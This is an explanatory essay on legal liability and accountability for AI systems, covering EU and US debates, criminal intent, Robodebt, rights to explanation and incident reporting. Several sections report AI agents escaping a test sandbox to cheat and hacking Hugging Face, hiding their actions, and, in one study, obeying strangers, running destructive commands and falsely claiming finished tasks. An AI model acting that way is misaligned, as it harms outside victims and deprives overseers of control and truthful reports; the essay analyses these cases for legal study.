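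The European Parliament was split over AI liability rules in October 2026. According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called their withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. The split does not follow party lines exactly. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk lists Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, among those who see gaps in the law.

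Kokalari's answer does not deal with compensation, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and use their systems but gives victims no right to damages. Van Sparrentak's comparison is also slightly out of date, since the product directive will soon treat AI software much like a charger. The better argument for a new law is that businesses can't claim under that directive, and neither can people harmed during a test before the product is on the market. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test and hit a business. Van Sparrentak wants a law that would cover testing.

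In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". This approach has some merit, because developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and a court can examine a harm that has happened instead of trying to predict one. But the threat of a lawsuit only deters developers if victims can win. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that existing law might hold nobody liable even if an agent did something a person could be prosecuted for.

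In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Taken literally, Bessent's statement comes close to supporting Trahan's bill, because negligence law makes creators liable only for what they build carelessly, not for everything they build. Someone who wants lawsuits to replace regulation also has a reason to want this kind of strict liability.

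Courts could take a long time to develop the law. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego told California's legislators that courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace. Meanwhile, companies are agreeing by contract which of them will pay for an agent's mistakes. These contracts do not bind consumers harmed by the agents, as Competition Policy International points out, but they may determine whether the developer or the deployer takes more care.

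### What payment leaves undone

Under strict liability, a company can owe millions without having done anything wrong, just as Feinberg's hiker owed compensation for the furniture he burned to survive. This helps a victim who needs money for medical care, but disappoints one who also wants to hear that somebody wronged her. The person who made the decision may never hear of the case, because an insurer pays and the company treats the premium as a cost of doing business.

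Punitive damages are an exception. The Miami jury was judging Tesla's conduct when it awarded $200 million, since Florida law allows such awards only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. But most claims end in a settlement, usually without an admission of fault and often before anyone has testified. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, more than a year and a half before investigators published their full account of the crash.

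Even a victim who wins a claim may not find out why the machine made the mistake. Moffatt received C$812.02, but Air Canada never explained why its chatbot had given the wrong answer.

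## What happens when an offence requires intent and no human had any?

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake even though nobody at the airline had meant to mislead a customer. A prosecutor would have had a harder case, because most serious crimes require a mental element, or mens rea, and when a machine does the act, there may be no human who had it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the agents got out on July 9 and broke into Hugging Face two days later. They took about 17,000 actions there in under two days. Nobody had told them to do this, and on OpenAI's account, as Klonick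 (2026) reports it, they were trying to cheat on the test rather than to attack anyone.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. On July 21 OpenAI said that the agents were its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had carried out the attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). OpenAI's incident report describes the agents' actions as "unintended". It also records that agents had found an unexpected way to communicate with one another in May and had caused an outage inside the company in early July.

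OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed.

Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, told OpenAI he planned to investigate its role. He sent the company 16 questions to answer by October 1, IAPP reported. His subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and the company said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

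At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident. Ohm said the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also introduces a person who meant to do it, and the actual case has no such person.

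### The hacking statute, element by element

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and thereby obtaining information from it. Most of these elements are easy for a prosecutor to prove.

The defendant can be a company, because the statute defines "person" to include firms and corporations. The definition's closing words, "legal or other entity", probably don't cover an AI agent. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in the light of the items before it, and here those are all human beings or organisations of human beings. The computer must be "protected", which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, so Hugging Face's servers qualify. Hugging Face had not authorised the access,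 and the agents took information.

The remaining requirement is that someone acted "intentionally". The agents got in, but the people at OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. If an employee had seen what was happening and let it continue, the access might count as intentional from that moment on. The Department of Justice's charging policy, *9-48.000*, last revised in 2022, requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit who helped develop its policy on security researchers, told Johnson that he would not look to the current statute to charge anyone over such hacks.

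A prosecutor could turn to the offences that involve damage, some of which sound less demanding.

| Offence | Mental element for getting in | Mental element for the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intent | No damage needed |
| Damage by transmitting code | Knowledge that one is transmitting it | Intent |
| Reckless damage | Intent | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss | Intent | None |

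The third offence requires only recklessness about the damage, and the fourth requires no mental element for the damage. But both require that someone intentionally accessed the computer. Under rules of this kind, a burglar who breaks a vase by accident can be guilty of breaking it, but only if he meant to enter the house.

Gabriel Weil warned, as Stanciuc reports, that nobody may be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. This is probably right about the hacking statute but too strong for the law as a whole, because a victim can still sue for negligence.

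### Lawyers who think the statute reaches further

Cohen and two colleagues at the law firm Ballard Spahr think a company could face charges for reckless damage if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks. They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. He had not wanted it to do so much harm, and he gave it no further directions after releasing it, but an appeals court upheld his conviction.

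The precedent is less useful here than it seems, because OpenAI intended neither the access nor the damage. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and the court held that the statute required intent to gain access but not intent to cause damage. Cohen and colleagues also cite a civil case in which a judge let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had damaged a car's system, but Porsche had also sent the update on purpose.

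Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know this was possible. After the second, third or fourth case, the next one would be "knowing". The Model Penal Code gives this argument some support. It treats people as knowing that they will cause a result if they are practically certain of it, and a company that runs enough tests can be practically certain that some agent will break into somebody's computer, without knowing when or whose.

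Even so, courts rarely treat this kind of knowledge as enough. A firm that digs tunnels for decades can be practically certain that some of its workers will die, but nobody charges it with knowingly killing them. The Justice Department's policy requires awareness of the facts about a particular instance of access, which is also hard to reconcile with Kajunju's view.

A company may not escape liability by avoiding knowledge of what its agent does. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points out that American courts treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of facts that would confirm a crime, as a form of knowledge. The law firm distinguishes a user who orders an agent to hack, a user who gives it a vague goal and asks no questions, and a user whose agent does something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Wilful blindness is most useful to prosecutors in the second case.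 The firm considers the third the hardest to prosecute, unless there is evidence that someone ignored warnings or disabled safety controls. The OpenAI incident does not fit cleanly into the third group, because safeguards had been disabled and there had been earlier odd behaviour.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI agents. The order can't change what prosecutors have to prove in those cases, because only Congress can do that.

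### Recklessness in releasing the system

When no human intended the break-in, the most natural approach is to judge the decision to run the system instead. Under the Model Penal Code, people are reckless when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Legislators could make it a crime to release or test an AI system recklessly, and perhaps negligently. Mishcon de Reya raises this possibility for Britain, whose Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990.

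It is less clear that OpenAI would be guilty of such an offence. Above the Law, a legal news site, compares the test to a crash test for which engineers have to remove the brakes. Removing safeguards is the standard way to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI had tried to contain the model. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company would have to "be substantially certain the crime would occur". That standard is closer to knowledge than to recklessness, which under the Model Penal Code requires much less than certainty.

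The crash-test comparison is partly fair, but engineers have reason to trust the walls around a crash test. By early July, OpenAI had twice seen its agents misuse one of its internal systems. Whether continuing was reckless depends on who knew about those episodes, how they interpreted them, and how much would have been lost by waiting.

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a company that records the danger before a test supplies part of the case against itself. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to document each decision about safeguards, because a careful analysis can show that the risk seemed justified. An offence of negligence would not reward ignorance in this way. The objection to such an offence is the one Greenberg raised about blame in general, that a lapse may show nothing worse than a failure to think, for which prison is a harsh punishment.

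### Innocent agents

A woman who wants to poison her neighbour can have a courier unknowingly deliver the poison. The law treats the courier as her instrument, or "innocent agent", and convicts her as if she had delivered it herself. This doctrine fits AI well when a person intends the crime. If a user tells an AI agent to steal a company's files, the user has the guilty mind that the offence requires, so the agent's lack of one doesn't matter.

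The doctrine of innocent agency does not help Hugging Face, because it moves guilt from an innocent instrument to the person who used it and cannot create guilt where there was none. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a case that reverses the usual roles. A user gives an AI agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by committing a crime, hiring people through an online labour platform to carry it out. One might rent a van and another collect a package, each believing the job to be honest. The people are innocent agents, but the planner is a machine that the law does not regard as having a mind.

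Laws against helping with a crime raise the same problem. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the queen. He had told a chatbot about his plan, and it had replied "That's very wise". English courts can convict a person for very little encouragement; one has said that "oh goody" would be enough. But an accessory must intend to encourage the crime. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed applying the state's law on aiding and abetting to the developers and deployers of autonomous systems, Forkast reported. Such a law ordinarily requires a crime and a helper who intends to help, and both may be missing when an agent acts on its own.

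### Fault in the company

Prosecutors could charge the company without naming a guilty employee. Under the US federal rule, though, a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees" (quoted in Mondaq). Combining what different employees knew, as the court did in the Bank of New England case, would not produce an intention none of them had.

Other rules base a company's liability on how it was run. Australia's federal criminal code lets prosecutors prove a company's intent by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act (2007) applies when gross failures in how an organisation manages its activities cause a death. British companies can also be guilty of failing to prevent bribery by people who work for them, unless they had adequate procedures to prevent it. Parliament or Congress could create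 a similar offence of failing to prevent an AI agent from hacking.

I think this is among the better proposals, because the decisions that mattered at OpenAI were about how to organise testing, and perhaps no single employee made them all. Its weakness is that the bribery offence still depends on a human who pays a bribe, so an offence for AI agents would have to describe the forbidden act without reference to anyone's intent. If adequate procedures are a defence, the company is in effect being tried for negligence.

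### Asking what a human would have meant

Ayres and Balkin worry that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, people could escape liability by using programs instead of employees. They propose objective standards, which would in practice apply to the people and organisations behind the programs. A court can require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that an actor intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

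The last option would fill the gap in the hacking statute directly. Lacey describes 19th-century courts taking the same approach to defendants who could not give evidence. But in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. Ayres and Balkin's main examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual outcome is a payment. Their approach is much easier to accept there than in a trial that could end in prison.

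One could instead look for intent in the machine. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating whatever an AI system does as the act of the company that deployed it and, where intent matters, asking whether the AI had it. On this approach, OpenAI itself hacked Hugging Face. Even if the agents only wanted to cheat, they could have intended the access, just as a student who breaks into an office to steal exam answers intends to enter the office. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, denies in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent went rogue, since it was asked to do something and did it. It could still have intended the access, if an agent can intend anything.

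The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses a test that avoids looking inside the machine. A court would ask whether a human who took the same actions would have broken the law. This is hard to apply because an AI agent can do things that no human could. Jurors would have to imagine one person, or perhaps 700, performing 17,000 actions in two days. That may not matter much for a plain break-in, but it would for offences such as market manipulation, where the wrong depends on a subtle state of mind.

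Both versions can be criticised as unfair, because even if an agent intended to break in, its intention was not OpenAI's. Civil law can make an employer pay for an employee's theft without treating the employer as a thief.

### Deterring the machine

In "'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn" (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor accept that some cases leave nobody to punish. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They think lawyers should ask what would prevent the conduct instead of looking for someone to blame. Economists have long modelled criminals as people who weigh gains against expected penalties. Real criminals often don't, but a machine built to maximise a reward might, so sanctions could deter it even though it cannot deserve them.

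Suppose a manipulation is worth 100 to the agent and there is a 10% chance of detection.

penalty needed to deter it = 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000

If the agent learns to hide and the chance of detection falls to 1%, the penalty has to rise to 10,000. The proposal's main practical problem is that a penalty for getting caught also gives the agent a reason to conceal what it does. The Hugging Face agents reportedly tried to hide what they had done. In addition, a penalty affects an agent's choices only if its developer has built or trained it to care about penalties, so the law would have to act on the developer first.

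Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledge that their system falls outside criminal law. Although it might prevent crimes, it would not condemn anyone for them.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

On about October 1, 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would amend the hacking statute so that both the operators and the developers of AI agents could face criminal and civil liability. A Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out its main provisions:

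- An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place, if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers.

Hawley described the bill as a response to reckless design and deployment, but the terms it applies to developers, "reasonable safeguards" and "should have known", are those of negligence. Every developer of a leading model now knows that its model can hack, so a trial would be mostly about whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI could no longer defend itself by saying that it had not intended the access, but it could still argue that isolating the test was a reasonable safeguard, and a jury would have to decide.

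Murphy said executives could go to prison if their products did damage. Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. A broader offence of recklessly releasing any program that breaks into computers would address that concern.

The bill was still a proposal on October 10, when Stanciuc described it. IAPP had said there was only a remote chance that Congress would pass any AI safety law before the November election. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

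### Condemnation or regulation?

Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from a penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. If a legislature removes the intent requirement from an offence, a conviction may no longer express condemnation.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to show that he intended or even knew of the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it. He was fined $250. With a penalty that small, the offence is a form of food regulation enforced through a criminal court. A prison sentence on the same basis would be hard to defend, because it would condemn a person severely without proof that they had done anything blameworthy.

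*The AI Criminal Mastermind* recommends strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. These would be regulation in much the same sense, but a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would regulate more directly. As described in the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. Penalties would be up to $20 million per violation, far more than Park paid, and would not involve a criminal conviction.

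An offence of recklessness is different, because a jury that convicts has found that somebody saw a serious danger to others and went ahead without a good enough reason. That deserves condemnation whether or not anyone wanted the harm. Negligence is borderline. Hart would have allowed punishment for it if the defendant could have taken care, and punishment is easier to justify for a company with a safety department than for a person who forgot.

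The name of the offence also matters. A manager convicted of hacking for approving a badly isolated test can legitimately complain that the conviction misdescribes what they did. "Reckless testing of a dangerous system" would be accurate, and prosecutors could bring that charge even if the agents escaped but, by luck, did not break into anything.

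## How can companies and public bodies be made to explain machine decisions?

To convict somebody of reckless testing, prosecutors must show that the person saw the danger and ignored it. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a company or a government department can owe an explanation even if no individual did that. Holding institutions accountable is also practical because they keep the records, have the money and are still there after the staff involved have left. But they can also be good at avoiding questions, as the Australian government was when it used a computer to collect welfare debts.

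### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay benefits it had supposedly overpaid. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person didn't explain why, a computer spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. But Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits, spreading her pay over the whole year would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

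averaged income = A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

actual income while on benefits = A$0 a fortnight

The computer would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work. It would bill her for benefits she had been fully entitled to, and could add a 10% penalty.

Robodebt "was not technically an AI system", as the lawyer Raymond Sun remarked in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It was easier to understand than a machine-learning system would have been, and anyone with a calculator could check its arithmetic. The failures were the decision to use that arithmetic and the way officials treated people who questioned it.

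It is fairly clear who made that decision. According to the public inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the idea came from officials at the Department of Human Services, who put it to two ministers in February 2015. Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, had already warned that averaging might conflict with the law, and the officials wrote in their memo that parliament would have to change the law first. Scott Morrison, the social services minister and a future prime minister, agreed that the departments should develop the plan. Within two weeks, a draft for cabinet said that no new law was needed and did not mention averaging. Cabinet approved the plan as part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

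Staff had previously checked by hand about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 notices a week.

### Asking the government to explain

People who received a notice had almost nobody to ask about it. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people reply online. The debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. To prove the calculation wrong, people might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

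The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into Robodebt in early 2017 and asked whether it was legal. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. It handed over the earlier warning only when he pressed for it, along with a false account of how the scheme had since changed. Human Services staff then contributed a good deal to his report, which found that the system calculated debts accurately. Ministers cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the investigation probably did more harm than good.

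Some people appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members cancelled debts because an average cannot prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging everybody else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. The tribunal had passed judgement, as Bovens's definition requires, but its decisions had no consequences beyond the individual case. In August 2018 an outside law firm also concluded, in draft advice, that averaging was not permissible, but Social Services never asked for a final version.

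Two cases in the Federal Court ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, told the government that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case, and the court declared that a debt based only on averages had no proper basis. A minister announced in November that the averaging would stop.

By then the flaw had been public knowledge for almost three years, since Australia's main welfare council described it in a letter to a minister in December 2016. More transparency about the calculation would have helped individuals, but the government already knew about the flaw, and its critics lacked the power to make it respond.

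### What the inquiry found and what the government repaid

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel evidence. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Holmes concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, she referred individuals to other bodies for investigation.

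The government had returned most of the money long before that. In 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose a claim against it for unjust enrichment, which means keeping money one has no right to. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.751 billion in debts. Nobody had to work out which official was at fault, because the government owed the money whether or not any official had acted dishonestly.

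The inquiry affected what victims received on top of their refunds. A first class action settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported that this settlement had not taken account of what the inquiry later uncovered, and the claimants' lawyers challenged it. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings ministers had hoped for.

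Holmes recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to get those decisions reviewed, that departments explain their systems in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. She also wanted a public body with the power to audit such systems. These are sensible reforms, though Holmes warned that much would depend on the will of the government of the day.

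### New York's chatbot

New York City meant its MyCity chatbot to help people run businesses. Farrar recounts that it told them they could take a cut of their workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Robodebt applied one bad rule that people in government had approved, whereas nobody at City Hall had written or approved the chatbot's advice.

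The city therefore could not explain an answer by pointing to the rule behind it. But it could explain the decisions people had made, including how they tested the chatbot, whether the tests covered employment law, and why the city left the chatbot online after journalists exposed the errors in March 2024.

MyCity was also easier to investigate from outside, because a reporter could ask it questions. The people it harmed were harder to find, since a waiter who lost tips would probably have blamed the restaurant and never heard of the chatbot. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot unusable and said he would close it to save money. Saving money was a bigger factor in that decision than any complaint about the chatbot's advice.

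### What Europeans can demand

People in the European Union have some legal rights to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human review, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

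A company could try to escape these duties by splitting the decision with somebody else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a low score for a customer, and the bank refused the loan. When the customer asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it answered only in general terms and called the details a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have had a duty to explain the score, and it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

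The court clarified what an explanation must contain in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor result in an automated credit check. The judges held that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had to explain how it had actually used the customer's data to reach the result. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not, because hardly anyone could understand it. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's.

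These rulings still leave out decisions in which a human plays a real part. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of those.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated, with serious effects | Based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, with serious adverse effects |
| Who must explain | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can include a credit agency | The deployer |
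| What the person can get | An explanation of how their data led to the result and, in most cases, human review | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Since when | 2018 | Probably not usable before December 2027 |

The last entry is a matter of interpretation, because Article 86 has little to apply to until the postponed rules on high-risk systems take effect.

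### Explaining a result and justifying it

An accurate account of how a computer reached a result may not give anyone a good reason to accept it. Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and its model gives an applicant 580. The lender tells her that with €3,000 less credit card debt she would have scored 604. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommended explanations of this kind in 2017, because they are easy to understand and don't require the company to disclose how its model works. The applicant learns what she could change, and she may also spot a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name.

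A loan applicant who is told that card debt put her score below the limit of 600 still doesn't know why the limit is 600 or why the lender counts card debt. If her postcode had lowered her score, the lender could truthfully tell her so, but she could reasonably ask whether lenders should judge people by where they live. Only the lender can justify these choices, perhaps by showing how often people who score below 600 fail to repay and that postcode is not acting as a proxy for ethnicity.

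The government could have explained the Robodebt calculation in one sentence. For many people, "If we had counted only the fortnights in which you worked, you would owe nothing" would have been enough. The government could not have justified the calculation, because the law did not allow the method. Some computer scientists, including Cynthia Rudin, want high-stakes decisions to rely on models simple enough for people to follow. This would make mistakes easier to find, but a simple model can still be used unlawfully, as Robodebt's was.

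A lender may have a good reason to refuse someone whose repayments would exceed her income, even if no engineer can trace how a neural network arrived at the refusal. But the lender may also make up a respectable reason afterwards. One way to check is to see whether it lends to other people whose repayments would exceed their income. If it does, that was not the real reason for the refusal. A regulator with access to the lender's files can make this comparison, though a single applicant can't.

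### Agents that several people can instruct

A regulator needs reliable records to compare cases, and these are harder to get for AI agents than for credit scores. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and virtual computers, and connected them to Discord, a chat service. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

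The study describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to one another. One agent was supposed to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

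The researchers were looking for failures and needed only one example to show that a failure was possible, so the study does not measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. The agents resisted some attacks, such as by refusing to help forge an email. They were also unreliable in more mundane ways, and people started most of their actions. Newer models may do better.

The false reports matter most for accountability, because an investigator who relies on an agent's own account of its work may get a false picture. These agents could also edit their memory files and operating instructions. Someone other than the agent has to keep the log where the agent can't change it, and has to keep it long enough. The six months that the AI Act requires of deployers would have been enough for the Philadelphia tip, but not for Robodebt, where some people found out about their debts years after the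 pay in question.

Identifying an agent's owner is less useful if other people can give the agent instructions. A digital tag naming the owner would show whose agent leaked a file, but a stranger may have asked for the file while the owner was asleep. The study also found that people could pose as an agent's owner. An investigator therefore needs to know who gave each instruction and how the agent checked their identity. If an agent hands parts of its task to others, each one must pass this information on, and a single gap can make the rest of the record useless.

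### Auditors and what they are allowed to see

Auditors can look for faults before anybody complains, but they often depend on the institution they are examining. The ombudsman relied on the departments' account of the law. The government hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix Robodebt but never took delivery of the firm's critical report. An auditor needs the right to demand documents and to publish findings without the institution's consent. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, similarly recommends independent investigations of serious incidents at AI companies and rules about what data those companies must preserve.

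### Reporting incidents

Companies have sometimes been slow to tell outsiders about incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the break-in, then wrote to a general public inbox, and later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google said nothing publicly about it for almost two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

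No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins, so the main reporting duties come from state laws. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 allow 72 hours. All three laws define such incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta say that no break-in so far has clearly qualified. Californian officials decided that even the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify.

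The time limits also start only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. If the law had covered the tip, that would have met a 15-day limit but not a 72-hour one. Neither limit would have shortened the longer delay, the 72 days before the discovery.

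The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but the office found the report inadequate and opened an investigation. OpenAI may not have had to report the attack, because the law's definition of a serious incident mentions deaths, damage to critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, but not hacking as such.

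In the United States, the White House tried to impose duties on AI companies by announcement. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip and 20 visa applications that a model had sent to the State Department, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, issued a statement to all AI companies. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reproduce it in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force told companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and work with those affected to prevent a repetition. It also told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to affected organisations and any Americans who had been harmed, and called all this "not optional".

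The demand for repair goes further than the state reporting laws, and it doesn't require a victim to show that anyone was at fault. But the statement does not define an incident, cite a law or mention a penalty. It is hard to see what the government would do to a company that ignored it, beyond threatening the company's contracts.

Three federal agencies published more precise but voluntary guidance later that month. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that it covers any significant act that nobody instructed and that exceeds the limits an operator has set, even if it affects no outsider. It also covers near misses, and the agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes. The task force discussed reporting standards again on November 12 but adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs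 Reporting* (2026).

Duties on the leading developers also leave much of the problem uncovered. Matias and Zhang point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that people have downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that researchers in Toronto built a computer worm that runs on freely available models. The developer of such a tool may never learn of the harm it causes.

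A company that reports candidly takes a risk, because a good report includes what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to find out. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements to protect companies that report early. US aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The same exclusions would make sense for AI, because protecting a report about an injury could leave the victim without evidence, while protecting a report about a near miss harms nobody.

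### Paperwork or consequences?

A sceptic will say that these requirements produce documents and change nothing, and some of the best evidence for that view comes from New York City. Since 2023, employers there who use automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly bias audit. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits for only 18. The others may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision and leaves each employer to judge whether its own tool does. State auditors reported in 2025 that they had found at least 17 problems among 32 companies where the city had found one.

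Robodebt also gives the sceptic some support. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. It could fine or demote those still working for the government, but not those who had left.

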